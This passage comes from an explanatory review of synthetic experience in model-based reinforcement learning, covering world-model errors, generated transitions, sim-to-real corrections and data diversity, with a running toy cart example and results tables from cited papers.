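where L is the most by which the true dynamics can stretch the gap between two states in one step. Without drag, two carts that receive the same force keep the same difference in velocity, so L is 1. With a drag of a quarter, the difference shrinks and L is 0.75. A pole that has begun to tip over is unstable, so small differences grow. The table uses L = 1.1 for this case and assumes a one-step error of 0.01:

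| Steps | Cart with drag (L = 0.75) | Cart without drag (L = 1) | Unstable system (L = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 11.64 |

The bound assumes that the model and the real system receive the same actions, but feedback can keep the error smaller. If the model adds 0.01 to every predicted velocity and the policy F = 1 − v reacts to each prediction, the predicted velocity is 1.01 at every step and the error does not grow.

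The bound also assumes that ε holds in every state the rollout reaches. Long rollouts often leave the recorded states, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that early errors do more damage to later predictions when this happens.

Several techniques reduce the problem. One is to train a separate model for each number of steps ahead, though *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as much harder than learning a single model. Another is layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network so that they cannot grow without limit. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), errors exploded in 16 of 18 test setups without it and in none with it. Longer rollouts may therefore be more practical than Janner and colleagues' results suggest. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*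 (2026) concludes that such techniques are useful but none eliminates the problem.

### Transformers that generate trajectories

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can generate a trajectory in the way a language model generates text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used one to extend its own training data:

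1. Divide the range of each number in the recordings into intervals and replace the number with a token for its interval. One time step becomes a token for each component of the state and action, one for the reward, and one for the sum of future rewards.
2. Train the transformer to predict each token from the ones before it.
3. After some epochs of ordinary training, take recorded trajectories, remove their last few steps, and let the transformer generate new ones.
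4. Keep the most confident results and train on them as well.

The measure of confidence is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the transformer gave to the tokens it generated. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of −0.16, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give −1.20. The filter therefore favours continuations that are typical of the recordings.

The program acts by using the transformer to search for a sequence of actions with a high predicted return, and it has no separate policy network.

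Wang and colleagues tested the method on nine D4RL datasets, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The average score over 15 seeds (five training runs with three evaluations each) was 81.9, compared with 70.1 for the same transformer without generated data. Training a second time on some of the recorded trajectories gave 69.4, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Adding random noise to the recorded states gave 71.1.

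On four harder tasks with a simulated hand, the best version raised the average score from 20.1 to 23.7, but another version lowered it to 19.4. Results on these tasks varied widely, and on one the best version scored 79.7 with a standard deviation of 60.

They compared two ways of generating the tokens. *Autoregressive* generation uses each new token as input for the next, while *teacher forcing* predicts every token from the recorded ones before it. Teacher forcing is faster but stays closer to the recordings. The table shows how far each kind of data was, as a distribution, from the recordings and from trajectories collected in the real environment during evaluation:

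| Source of extra data | Distance from recordings (× 10⁻³) | Distance from real trajectories (× 10⁻³) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.7 | 33.1 | 71.1 |
| Teacher forcing | 9.8 | 12.2 | 79.9 |
| Autoregressive | 26.2 | 7.6 | 81.9 |

Autoregressive data differed most from the recordings but least from real trajectories. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that autoregressive data extends the recordings while staying consistent with the true dynamics. However, the measure also depends on which states and actions the trajectories contain, so it does not test the dynamics alone.

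As with MBPO, generating short segments worked best. In tests with teacher forcing, performance generally fell as the generated segments got longer, and Wang and colleagues recommend generating a single step in most cases. Keeping too many of the generated trajectories also lowered performance, because it let in more low-confidence ones.

### Diffusion models that generate whole transitions

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Experience Replay*, used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce each transition whole, without rollouts. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded transitions and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new transition, the program starts from pure noise and removes it over 128 steps.

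For the cart, a transition consists of the velocity, the force, the reward and the next velocity. All real transitions satisfy v′ = v + F, so they lie on a surface in four-dimensional space. A well-trained diffusion model turns random noise into new points close to that surface.

No generated transition depends on an earlier one, so errors can't build up over a rollout. The drawback is that the data follow the recorded behaviour rather than the current policy's.

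In the offline tests, Lu and colleagues discarded the original data and trained only on 5 million generated transitions. Average scores on the running and walking tasks hardly changed for any of three algorithms (59.0 to 60.0, 62.1 to 63.7, and 92.9 to 92.6). On simulated mazes, all three averages rose, one from 82.6 to 102.9. Each result is an average over eight seeds.

The benefits were greater when real data were scarce. On one Walker2d dataset, a policy trained on data generated from only 3% of the recordings came close to the original performance. On another, cut to 15% of its size, generated data gave much better results than random noise or Ball and colleagues' dynamics augmentation. The comparison didn't change the robot's physics, so it doesn't show that augmentation is worse for robustness.

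Lu and colleagues also checked generated transitions against the simulator. The generated transitions were generally further from the recorded data than transitions with added noise, but their next states and rewards were much closer to the true ones. This is the best direct evidence that a generator can produce new experience and still follow the recorded dynamics.

With one of the three algorithms, generated data also made larger networks useful. A larger policy and Q-function scored 65.9 when trained on generated data but 59.5 when trained on the recordings. The other two algorithms showed no such gain.

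The method also works online if the program keeps retraining the diffusion model on new experience. Soft actor-critic trained on half real and half generated data matched or beat a specialized data-efficient algorithm on most of the six tasks tested. Prioritized Generative Replay and BiTrajDiff are later diffusion-based generators.

### When generated data prevent learning

MBPO became a standard algorithm largely because of its results on OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of test tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, repeated the tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. MBPO is soft actor-critic plus generated data, so comparing it with soft actor-critic alone isolates the effect of that data.

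On six Gym tasks, MBPO with one-step rollouts consistently outperformed soft actor-critic. On 15 control-suite tasks, it at best roughly matched soft actor-critic. On six of those 15 (seven by a later paper's count), its policy never became better than a random one, although soft actor-critic improved immediately. A second algorithm that trains on generated data, Aligned Latent Models, failed in the same way.

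Compounding errors can't explain this, because the rollouts had only one step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested several other explanations:

- *Model error.* In Gym, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the correct prediction. In the failing tasks it stayed above 25%, and above 100% for the hopper.
- *The amount of generated data.* On the two failing tasks they examined, a higher share of generated data led to lower returns. For a humanoid learning to stand, even a small share did severe damage.
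- *Poor settings.* They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 training runs and found none that worked consistently.
- *Loss of the ability to learn.* Networks can become harder to train over time, and resetting them can help. Periodically resetting the policy and Q-function made MBPO work on two four-legged tasks, but soft actor-critic with the same resets did better still.

They also replaced the learned model with the simulator. The policies then improved on tasks where they had failed completely, but MBPO still did not consistently beat soft actor-critic on four of the six tasks. Sims and colleagues had similarly found that MOPO failed even with exact dynamics.

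Not every algorithm that trains on generated data fails this way. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model, does very well on the control suite.

### Two causes and a repair

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. To study the model separately from the policy, they trained soft actor-critic on a humanoid standing task, then gradually fed its recorded experience to MBPO's networks. This gave the networks good data that MBPO could not have collected itself.

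The first problem was a mismatch in scale between the change in state and the reward. Each network predicts both and is trained to minimize their combined error. Suppose the loss is the squared error, a change in state is about 10, and the reward is 0.5. Getting the change wrong by 10% adds 1 to the loss, but predicting a reward of 0 adds only 0.25. Improving the reward prediction therefore does little to reduce the loss. In the humanoid task, the predicted rewards stayed near zero although many real ones were much higher.

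These false rewards dominated the Q-function's training, because 95% of each batch was generated. If the true reward is 0.8 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the correct Q-value is 80. If 95% of the training examples have a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.04 and the Q-value drops to 4, which leaves the policy almost nothing to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil fixed this by rescaling each predicted quantity by its own mean and spread in the replay buffer. The predicted rewards became accurate and the humanoid began to learn, but it still did worse than when trained with soft actor-critic.

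The second problem was *residual prediction*, in which the network predicts the change s′ − s instead of the next state s′. Residual prediction is common because most quantities change little between steps. For the cart without drag, the change in velocity is F/m whatever the current velocity, so it's simpler to learn than the next velocity. In the humanoid task, however, predictions of the change were much more uncertain than predictions of the next state. MBPO samples its generated states from the predicted distribution, so this uncertainty entered the training data. Predicting the next state directly reduced the uncertainty and improved the policy.

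The evidence for this second cause is weaker. The uncertainty comparison shows only one representative seed, and the paper does not establish exactly why residual prediction inflates uncertainty in these tasks.

The repaired algorithm, Fixing That Free Lunch, makes both changes. Across the seven failing tasks, with three seeds per setting, rescaling alone gave modest gains, but direct prediction alone left returns close to random. The full algorithm beat soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks (three humanoid and two four-legged), using six seeds. It also matched MBPO on all six Gym tasks. A larger model improved some results further, though the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which tasks benefited.

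The two hopper tasks still failed. The hopper has a contact sensor whose reading changes abruptly, but the model predicts a single bell curve for each quantity. If a sensor reads either 0 or 10, such a curve may centre on 5, a value that never occurs. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor, the repaired algorithm matched soft actor-critic at standing but not at hopping, for reasons that are unknown.

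These results also matter for dynamics augmentation, because scaling the predicted changes would not fix a model that predicts the wrong rewards. Ball and colleagues tested their method on robots from the Gym family, where MBPO's model already worked.

### Filtering generated transitions

An obvious precaution is to discard generated transitions that are likely to be wrong. Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, built an offline method called MoReBRAC around this idea. A recurrent network generates transitions, and each one must pass three checks:

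- *Similarity to the data.* A *variational autoencoder*, trained on the recorded states and actions, scores each generated pair. The program discards pairs that look unfamiliar and ends the rollout if one looks very unfamiliar.
- *Sensitivity.* The program slightly changes the input and discards the transition if the prediction changes a lot.
- *Agreement.* The program repeats the prediction three times with random parts of the network switched off and discards the transition if the results differ too much.

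The program also reduces the reward of transitions that pass but look somewhat unfamiliar. It divides the reward by 1 plus a penalty, so a penalty of 1 turns a reward of 2 into 1. This works only for positive rewards. The cart's rewards are never positive, and dividing −0.5 by 2 gives −0.25, which would make the doubtful transition more attractive.

The policy first trains on recorded data alone. Later batches are 60% recorded and 30% generated, and the last 10% consists of transitions with especially high or low rewards. The table compares average scores over five seeds with two methods that use no generated data. One of them, ReBRAC, is the method that MoReBRAC uses to train its policy:

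| Recorded data | ReBRAC | SAC-RND | MoReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.67 | 21.97 | 22.97 |
| Medium | 83.37 | 83.40 | 83.39 |
| Expert | 106.10 | 105.63 | 102.37 |
| Full replay | 97.13 | 97.97 | 98.90 |
| All twelve datasets | 76.32 | 77.24 | 76.90 |

MoReBRAC's overall lead over ReBRAC is small and depends on one dataset, the random hopper data, where it scored 19.1 and ReBRAC scored 8.1. Across the other eleven datasets, ReBRAC was slightly better on average.

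Even the gain on random data may not come from filtering. Agand and Chen trained the generator on expert, medium and random recordings together, so a policy meant to learn only from random data could benefit indirectly from expert data, while ReBRAC could not. A fair test would require training the generator only on the dataset that the policy uses.

The ablations show more clearly how much bad generated data can hurt. Agand and Chen removed one component at a time and averaged the scores over three seeds:

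| Component removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.91 |
| Similarity check | 29.64 |
| Reward penalty | 66.66 |
| Agreement check | 72.57 |
| Mixed sampling | 75.05 |
| Sensitivity check | 75.34 |
| Prioritized buffer | 76.15 |

Without the similarity check, the score was less than half of what ReBRAC achieved with no generated data. The reward penalty and the rule for ending rollouts use the same similarity score, so removing the check may have disabled them too. The other two checks made much less difference.

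Filtering did not prevent the failures that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found. They tested two methods that build on MBPO and filter its generated transitions, using the humanoid standing task. M2AC keeps the half of the transitions on which the networks agree most and lowers their rewards according to the remaining disagreement. MACURA, the method of Frauenknecht and colleagues, rejects transitions on which disagreement exceeds a threshold, so it can reject all of them. Neither method learned anything useful with MBPO's original model, but both did after the two repairs to the model.

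This is probably because the networks can agree on a wrong prediction. If the true reward is 0.8 and all the networks predict about 0.02, they agree closely and the transition passes. Lowering its reward further increases the error. MACURA's score, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil define it, compares only the predicted next states, so it could not detect a wrong reward. M2AC always keeps half of the transitions, even if all of them are bad.

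This test covered only one task, with one-step rollouts and little tuning. Filters may help more in long rollouts, where they can stop a trajectory before it drifts too far. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, an uncertainty threshold reliably separated out the worst errors, but only for models with layer normalization. *Towards Safe World Models* cites other work in which unreliable uncertainty estimates reduced performance. Filtering therefore seems useful for removing occasional errors from a sound model, but it can't make up for a poor one.

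Some filters also discard transitions that could make a policy more robust to new dynamics. Suppose a transformer trained on the drag-free cart generates a transition in which an unpushed cart slows from 2 to 1.8. This would be a useful example of drag, but a confidence filter would discard it because the transformer gives it a low probability. Agand and Chen describe their method as interpolation within the recorded data, and they warn that no amount of generated data can recover a basic feature of the environment that the recordings lack.

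## Generating dynamics that the data do not contain

A model trained only on a drag-free cart can't learn about drag, so an engineer who wants it to generate drag has to supply other information. This information can come from recordings of other carts, a large collection of artificial environments, or a short recording of the cart that the policy will control.

### Mixing several environments

Suppose the engineer has recordings of two carts of mass 1. One has no drag, and the other loses a fifth of its velocity at each step. An encoder gives the first cart the description 0 and the second the description 1, and a network learns to predict the next velocity from the description, the velocity and the force. If its predictions vary smoothly with the description, a value of 0.5 produces a cart that loses a tenth of its velocity at each step. A value of 1.25 may produce one that loses a quarter,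 which is more drag than any recording contains. The engineer doesn't need an equation for drag, or even to know that the carts differ in drag. But if neither recorded cart has drag, mixing their descriptions won't produce a cart that does.

Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, trained policies on mixtures of this kind:

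1. Fourteen copies of the policy each practise a training task. An encoder turns each copy's experience into a description of its task, called a latent vector.
2. Draw random weights and add up the weighted vectors to describe an imaginary task.
3. Two more copies practise imaginary tasks, each with its own weights.
4. Update the policy on the experience of all sixteen copies, then return to step 1 with new tasks and new weights.

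The weights for n tasks are

(α_1, …, α_n) = β · Dirichlet(1, …, 1) − (β − 1)/n

The Dirichlet distribution draws n positive weights that sum to 1. At β = 1, the formula leaves them unchanged, so every mixture lies between the training tasks. A larger β spreads the weights further apart but keeps their sum at 1. With two tasks and β = 2, a draw of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 1.3 and −0.3, and the mixture lies beyond the first task.

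Latent dynamics mixture, despite its name, mixed only the rewards in the experiments. A decoder network calculated the imaginary task's rewards while the policy moved through a training environment with its usual dynamics. Lee and Chung leave mixing the transitions to future work.

The main test was a grid with a hidden goal, which had 18 possible positions in training and 27 different ones in testing. Over eight seeds, the policy reached an average of 19 of the 27 new goals, more than policies trained without imaginary tasks. It also did better than those policies when simulated robots had to run in new directions, reach new positions or keep to new speeds.

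Mixing dynamics would probably raise some of the same difficulties. The decoder tended to ignore the latent vector, because it had learned which squares could hold a goal and gave no reward anywhere else. Lee and Chung fixed this by randomly hiding 70% of the decoder's other input during training. Without that step, the method barely improved on ordinary training. A dynamics model could fail in the same way if it can identify each cart from its typical velocities, without using the description.

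Mixing many environments also averages out their differences. With 14 environments and β = 1, the standard deviation of the mixtures is only about a quarter of that of the original environments. When a simulated ant had to reach goals in all directions, most of the mixed goals were near the starting point, so Lee and Chung used β = 2, which doubles the spread. In another grid test, larger values of β raised returns for goals outside the training range but lowered them for goals within it.

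*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which trains language-model agents on synthetic experience. A language model simulates a website or another text environment by predicting the next page and the reward after each action. It also writes new tasks, based on tasks the agent completes only some of the time. Only the tasks are varied, because the model is meant to imitate the environment's recorded behaviour. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, agents trained this way succeeded 9.1% to 14.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% to 7.3% after reinforcement learning on the real sites.

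### World models that receive the context

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) varied the dynamics by training DreamerV3 policies on data from simulators with 100 different settings of gravity, pole length or motor strength. Both the policy and their contextual world model receive the setting as an input, and the world model uses it to predict the next state, the observation and the reward.

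They compared this design with two simpler ones, which hid the setting or added it to the observations. Within the training range, all three scored above 0.92 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 an expert for that setting. The table shows scores outside the range, with ten seeds per method:

| Task and quantity varied | One setting in training | Varied, setting hidden | Varied, setting observed | Contextual world model |
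|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images, pole length | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Walker from sensors, motor strength | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Walker from sensors, gravity and motor strength | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Walker from images, gravity and motor strength | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Training on varied settings helped in every row. The contextual model was best overall, but a simpler design did better when both of the walker's quantities left the training range. All the methods performed much worse outside that range, so these models interpolate much better than they extrapolate.

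A contextual model can also generate dynamics on demand by taking a state recorded with one pole length, switching the input to another length and continuing the rollout from there. Prasanna and colleagues checked this by looking at reconstructed images. For a pole longer than any in training, the contextual model reconstructed the longest training pole with extra pixels at the top, while the model that received the length as an observation reconstructed the longest training pole unchanged. Prasanna and colleagues did not train a policy on such rollouts, so between them the two studies have tested a policy trained on imaginary rewards and a model that can generate new dynamics, but not a policy trained on generated dynamics.

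### Inferring the dynamics from a short history

The contextual model requires the pole length as an input. A sequence model trained on many environments can instead infer the dynamics from recent transitions, without any change to its weights, much as the cart's policy with memory calculated the mass after one push.

Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, built such a model at DeepMind, a transformer that predicts trajectories token by token, like the one Wang and colleagues used. Schubert and colleagues used it for planning, with random action sequences as candidates, and did not train a policy in it.

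To test the model on unfamiliar dynamics, they generated simulated walkers with random bodies and between 4 and 20 joint movements. They trained the transformer on expert recordings from up to 10,000 bodies, then used it to control ten new ones. The largest version, with 362 million parameters, reached about half the maximum return without further training.

The same network failed when it had to choose actions by imitating the experts, even when it started with a history of expert behaviour on the new body. An imitation policy of this kind trained on a single body reached about 80% of the maximum, so the network was large enough. Schubert and colleagues suggest that behaviour is harder to generalize than dynamics because similar bodies can need very different gaits. Some walkers moved best by crawling like a centipede and others by rolling.

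The model generalized much less well when its training environments were few and varied. Schubert and colleagues trained it on 80 environments, including other standard control tasks but not CartPole, and found that it did not work on CartPole without further training. After fine-tuning on CartPole data, it performed as well as a transformer trained from scratch on 100 to 1,000 times as much data. But with only ten episodes of data, a small ordinary network trained from scratch outperformed both. On a standard two-legged walker, training on the 80 environments gave no significant benefit even after fine-tuning. Schubert and colleagues think the environments were too sparse a sample and there was too little fine-tuning data for such a complex target.

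Planning with the transformer is also slow. A 77-million-parameter version predicted about 500 tokens per second on one chip, so choosing a single action could take tens of seconds in extreme cases. Using the transformer to generate training data for a small, fast policy would avoid this delay during deployment.

### A world model trained on random networks

The One-Shot World Model does generate such training data. Ferreira, Schlageter and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot World Models Using a Transformer Trained on a Synthetic Prior*, trained a transformer without data from any real machine or standard simulator. Every artificial environment consists of small neural networks with random weights, one for each component of the state. Each network takes in the whole previous state and the action, and outputs the next value of its component. Some components also follow simple laws of motion:

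v_(t+1) = v_t + a_t Δt − g Δt

p_(t+1) = p_t + v_(t+1) Δt

where p is position, v velocity, a the action, g gravity and Δt the length of a time step. The reward comes from another random network, or is 1 at every step in half of the cases.

The transformer receives 500 to 1,000 transitions from one artificial environment and learns to predict the results of further actions there. For a real task, Ferreira and colleagues gave it 1,000 transitions collected with random actions. They then trained a policy inside the model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested it on the real task. The table shows average returns over three seeds:

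| Task | Trained in the One-Shot World Model | Trained on the real task | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 5.2 | 5.2 | −14.2 |
| CartPole | 196.5 | 200.0 | 21.3 |
| SimpleEnv (move a point to the centre of a line) | −4.7 | −0.8 | −256.2 |
| Reacher | −10.2 | −4.6 | −42.8 |
| Pendulum | −1,185 | −269 | −1,230 |
| MountainCar | −200.0 | −110.5 | −200.0 |

Surprisingly, a model trained only on random networks can be used to train a policy to balance a pole. This gave a CartPole return of 191.7, so the laws of motion may not be necessary. On Pendulum and MountainCar, though, the method was little or no better than random actions. In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and random actions explore only a small part of the task.

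These returns also depended on more real data than the 1,000 transitions. Ferreira and colleagues tested each policy on the real task at regular intervals during training and kept the best version. Without that selection, some policies improved and then got worse. On SimpleEnv, the worst one fell almost to where it had started.

### Which transitions to show the model

The history has to show how the new environment differs. If a cart never goes faster than 0.1, a drag of 0.25 changes its velocity by at most 0.025 per step, which noise can easily hide. Transitions at higher speeds would show the drag clearly.

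Ferreira and colleagues compared five ways of collecting the 1,000 transitions, including random actions, expert actions and mixtures of the two. They measured the model's prediction error on a separate set of expert and random behaviour. Expert actions alone usually gave poor predictions. On CartPole, they produced almost three times the error of random actions, while a half-and-half mixture produced a sixth of the error of random actions.

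They then trained new policies using the transitions that had given the lowest error on each task:

| Task | Error, random actions | Error, best choice | Return, random actions | Return, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 0.468 | 0.203 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| CartPole | 0.0048 | 0.0008 | 196.5 | 108.0 |
| SimpleEnv | 0.380 | 0.103 | −4.7 | −2.5 |
| Pendulum | 0.025 | 0.018 | −1,185 | −1,245 |
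| MountainCar | 0.00065 | 0.00001 | −200.0 | −200.0 |

Better predictions led to a better policy only on SimpleEnv. On CartPole, the return fell by almost half. With three seeds, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the CartPole result is hard to attribute to chance. One possible reason for it is that average error is a poor measure of accuracy in the particular states a policy visits as it learns, where a few large errors can be enough to make it learn the wrong actions.

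### Learning what the simulator omits

An engineer who already has a simulator can keep it and train a network only on its mistakes. Golemo, Taïga and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Neural-Augmented Robot Simulation*, called this Neural-Augmented Simulation. They collected the data as follows:

1. Put the simulated robot in the same state as the real one.
2. Choose an action, for example at random, and carry it out on both.
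3. Record the two resulting states.
4. Reset the simulated robot to the real robot's new state and return to step 2.

A recurrent network then learns to predict the difference between the two results. During policy training, the program adds its prediction to every simulated step:

corrected next state = simulated next state + φ(s, a, h, simulated next state)

Here φ is the network and h is its memory of earlier steps. Memory is useful because the error may depend on the past. For example, with backlash (slack between a joint's gears), the error depends on which way the joint last moved.

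For the cart, the simulator predicts v + F but the real cart reaches v + F − 0.25v, so the network learns a correction of −0.25v without anyone having to suspect drag beforehand. A policy trained in the corrected simulator can learn the rule F = 1 − 0.75v, which is perfect under drag.

Golemo and colleagues first tested the method between two simulators, one of which had backlash. On a task in which an arm pushes a cylinder, the policy needed only about 100 recorded trajectories to match one trained directly with backlash, which had needed 3,000 to 4,000. The method worked less well on the harder Striker task, in which an arm hits a ball towards a distant goal. Even with 5,000 trajectories, the policy aimed correctly but hit the ball too softly. The arm had seldom touched the ball during the random actions used for recording, so the network had little data for learning to correct the simulator's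 collisions.

They then used a cheap six-jointed arm that had to touch a moving shield with a pencil as often as possible in ten seconds. They recorded 500 episodes of random movement, about half an hour in total, without the pencil or shield. Three policies trained in the corrected simulator scored significantly better on the real arm than three trained in the original simulator. The correction was not specific to this task, so engineers could reuse it to train the same arm for other tasks.

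Golemo and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict the real arm's motion without a simulator. Its average squared error on the arm's trajectories was 0.008, compared with 0.063 for the corrected simulator and 0.120 for the uncorrected one. Yet policies trained with it scored no better than those trained in the uncorrected simulator. Golemo and colleagues think the network had overfitted to the recorded movements, while the simulator still gave reasonable predictions for new ones. As with the One-Shot World Model, the lowest prediction error did not produce the best policy.

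### Adapting a walking robot in a learned model

Dai and colleagues replace the simulator completely once they have real data, but they first use it to train the dynamics model. Their robot is a 19 kg biped with point feet, and they adapt its policy in four stages:

1. Train a policy and a transformer dynamics model together in a simulator with randomized parameters.
2. Record about 30 minutes of walking under the new conditions, using 20 different policies saved during the first stage.
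3. Fine-tune the dynamics model on these recordings.
4. Freeze the model and improve the policy with PPO on rollouts in it, with an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's.

The reward depends on some quantities that the robot's sensors do not measure, such as the speed of the body. A second part of the model, trained in the simulator and then frozen, predicts these quantities.

Dai and colleagues compared the method with four alternatives in a different simulator, either with a 15 kg load on the robot or with friction reduced to 0.25. The narrow randomization covered loads up to 3 kg and friction down to 0.4, while the wide one covered both test conditions. Each result is an average over three seeds:

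| Method | Success with the load | Success with low friction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, wide randomization | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with fitted mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Policy adapted in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomization scored zeros because it stayed stable by walking on its knees. Dai and colleagues wanted upright walking, so they counted this as failure. Rapid Motor Adaptation trained on the same wide range and did much better, so the range alone was not the problem. Its speed errors on the slippery floor were also almost the same as the adapted policy's.

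Fitting the simulator's parameters worked for the load but not for the floor, where the fitted friction was 0.89 and the true value was 0.25. The learned model used the same recordings and did not have this problem.

The variety of the recordings made a large difference. When Dai and colleagues used data from a single policy, the model predicted steady walking for another policy that actually fell immediately. In a separate test, they kept the data at 40,000 transitions and varied only the number of policies that produced it. The adapted policy's normalized return rose from 0.15 with data from one policy to 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

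Success at low friction also varied with rollout length, from 87% with 10 steps to 94% with 100 steps (two seconds) and 13% with 1,000, probably because prediction errors accumulate over long rollouts. Without the uncertainty penalty, success fell to 78%, and a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 60%.

On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface. The adapted policy succeeded in four of the five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. These samples are small. Dai and colleagues also report no real-world trials of the other methods, so the evidence that their method beats Rapid Motor Adaptation comes only from simulation.

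### Targeted correction and broad variation

Neural-Augmented Simulation and the walking-robot method both make a targeted correction that fits the training dynamics to one machine or condition. Each used about half an hour of real data. That much data is easy to collect with a small arm on a table, but a walking robot has to collect it under conditions that it can't yet handle. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as their next problem. For a rare event, such as a motor failing in mid-stride, there may be no opportunity to collect data.

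Training with broad variation in the dynamics, such as domain randomization or random torque functions, needs no data from deployment and prepares one policy for many conditions. But the variation may cover the deployment conditions poorly, or it may make the policy too cautious.

For the cart, a targeted correction for drag gives the policy F = 1 − 0.75v, which is perfect as long as the drag remains. If a mechanic then removes the cause of the drag, the same policy drives the cart too fast. The velocity settles at 1.33, and the ten-step return is −2.89, which is worse than the original policy's return of −1.84 under drag.

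Suppose another policy is trained on every level of drag from none to a quarter and can remember its last step. It reaches a velocity of 1 with its first push, assumes an intermediate amount of drag for the second, and calculates the true amount from the result. Its return is about −0.13 on either cart. It needs no recording from the real cart, but its designer had to think of including drag.

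## How diverse the augmented data should be

An engineer who wants varied training data first has to decide what should vary. "Diverse" can mean at least four things:

- *More states.* The data include more velocities or positions.
- *More distinct dynamics.* The data come from more carts, even if the carts are nearly identical.
- *Wider dynamics.* The carts differ more from each other.
- *More varied behaviour.* The policies that collected the data chose a greater variety of actions.

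A dataset can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another, as these three examples show:

| Recordings | Total steps | Distinct carts | Range of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cart, random forces at all velocities | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 only |
| A thousand carts, 1,000 steps each | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Three carts, 1,000 steps each | 3,000 | 3 | 0.5, 1 and 2 |

A policy trained on the single cart learns F = 1 − v, however many steps the recordings contain. Training on the thousand carts adds almost nothing, because that rule already brings each of them within about 0.01 of the target velocity in one push. Estimating the cart's mass noticeably improves control only in the smallest dataset.

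Varied behaviour matters because a model can't learn the effects of actions that nobody tried. If the recorded policy always applied F = 1 − v to a cart of mass 1, the next velocity would be 1 in every recording. The rule v′ = v + F would fit this data perfectly, but so would v′ = 1, which ignores the force. A few random pushes would show which rule is right. Dai and colleagues' walking robot likewise needed recordings from many different policies.

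### More states from the same dynamics

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) recombines recorded transitions to create new states without a learned simulator. If two billiard balls are far apart, neither affects the other's next move, so the program can replace one ball's motion with its motion from another recording. The balls must not interact in either recording or in the new combination. With n recordings of m independent objects, there are up to n^m combinations, so 1,000 recordings of three balls could produce a billion.

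This helped greatly when data were scarce. In a simulated game of Pong with 25,000 recorded transitions, adding one recombined transition for each real one raised the average success rate over ten seeds from 13.2% to 43.8%. But every recombined ball moves as it did in some recording, so the data contain no heavier balls or stickier table.

Recombination can also leave some states very rare. If a ball is near a wall in 1% of recordings and the program picks each ball independently, three balls are near the wall in one sample in a million. *MoCoDA* (2022), which presents a later method of this kind, describes the problem and suggests reweighting the samples so that all supported combinations occur at more similar rates.

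Generating trajectories with a learned model can reduce the variety of states. Pitis and colleagues trained three kinds of model on a simulated world of bouncing shapes. All three predicted the next state fairly accurately, but when they generated whole trajectories from their own predictions, they handled collisions badly, and the shapes often came to rest at fixed points after a few steps. Pitis and colleagues judged this from example trajectories and did not measure the loss of variety.

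The cart shows how a small error can have this effect. Suppose a model of the drag-free cart has learned v′ = 0.95v + F. At velocity 1, its prediction is off by only 0.05. But if carts start at velocities between 0 and 4 and coast for 50 steps, the model predicts that all of them will slow to below 0.31. The engineer could generate a million transitions this way, most of them describing a nearly stationary cart.

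Longer rollouts are therefore useful only if the model is accurate enough. In the Pong experiments, five-step rollouts from an ensemble like MBPO's gave better policies than one-step rollouts, which Pitis and colleagues attribute partly to the more diverse data. With a less accurate transformer, five-step rollouts made the policies worse.

### When a model's errors are useful

The model that slows every cart adds unintended drag. An error like this is useful variation only if it makes the model harder for the policy to exploit during training and leaves the task unchanged.

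Suppose a good action earns a reward of −0.2 and a bad one earns −1, but the model wrongly predicts 0 for the bad action. A policy trained in this model will learn the bad action. If the policy instead trains in ten versions of the model, and only one has this error, the bad action's average reward is −0.9, so the policy learns the good one. All ten versions may contain errors, but the policy can't exploit an error that appears in only one of them. If every version had the same error, using ten would not help.

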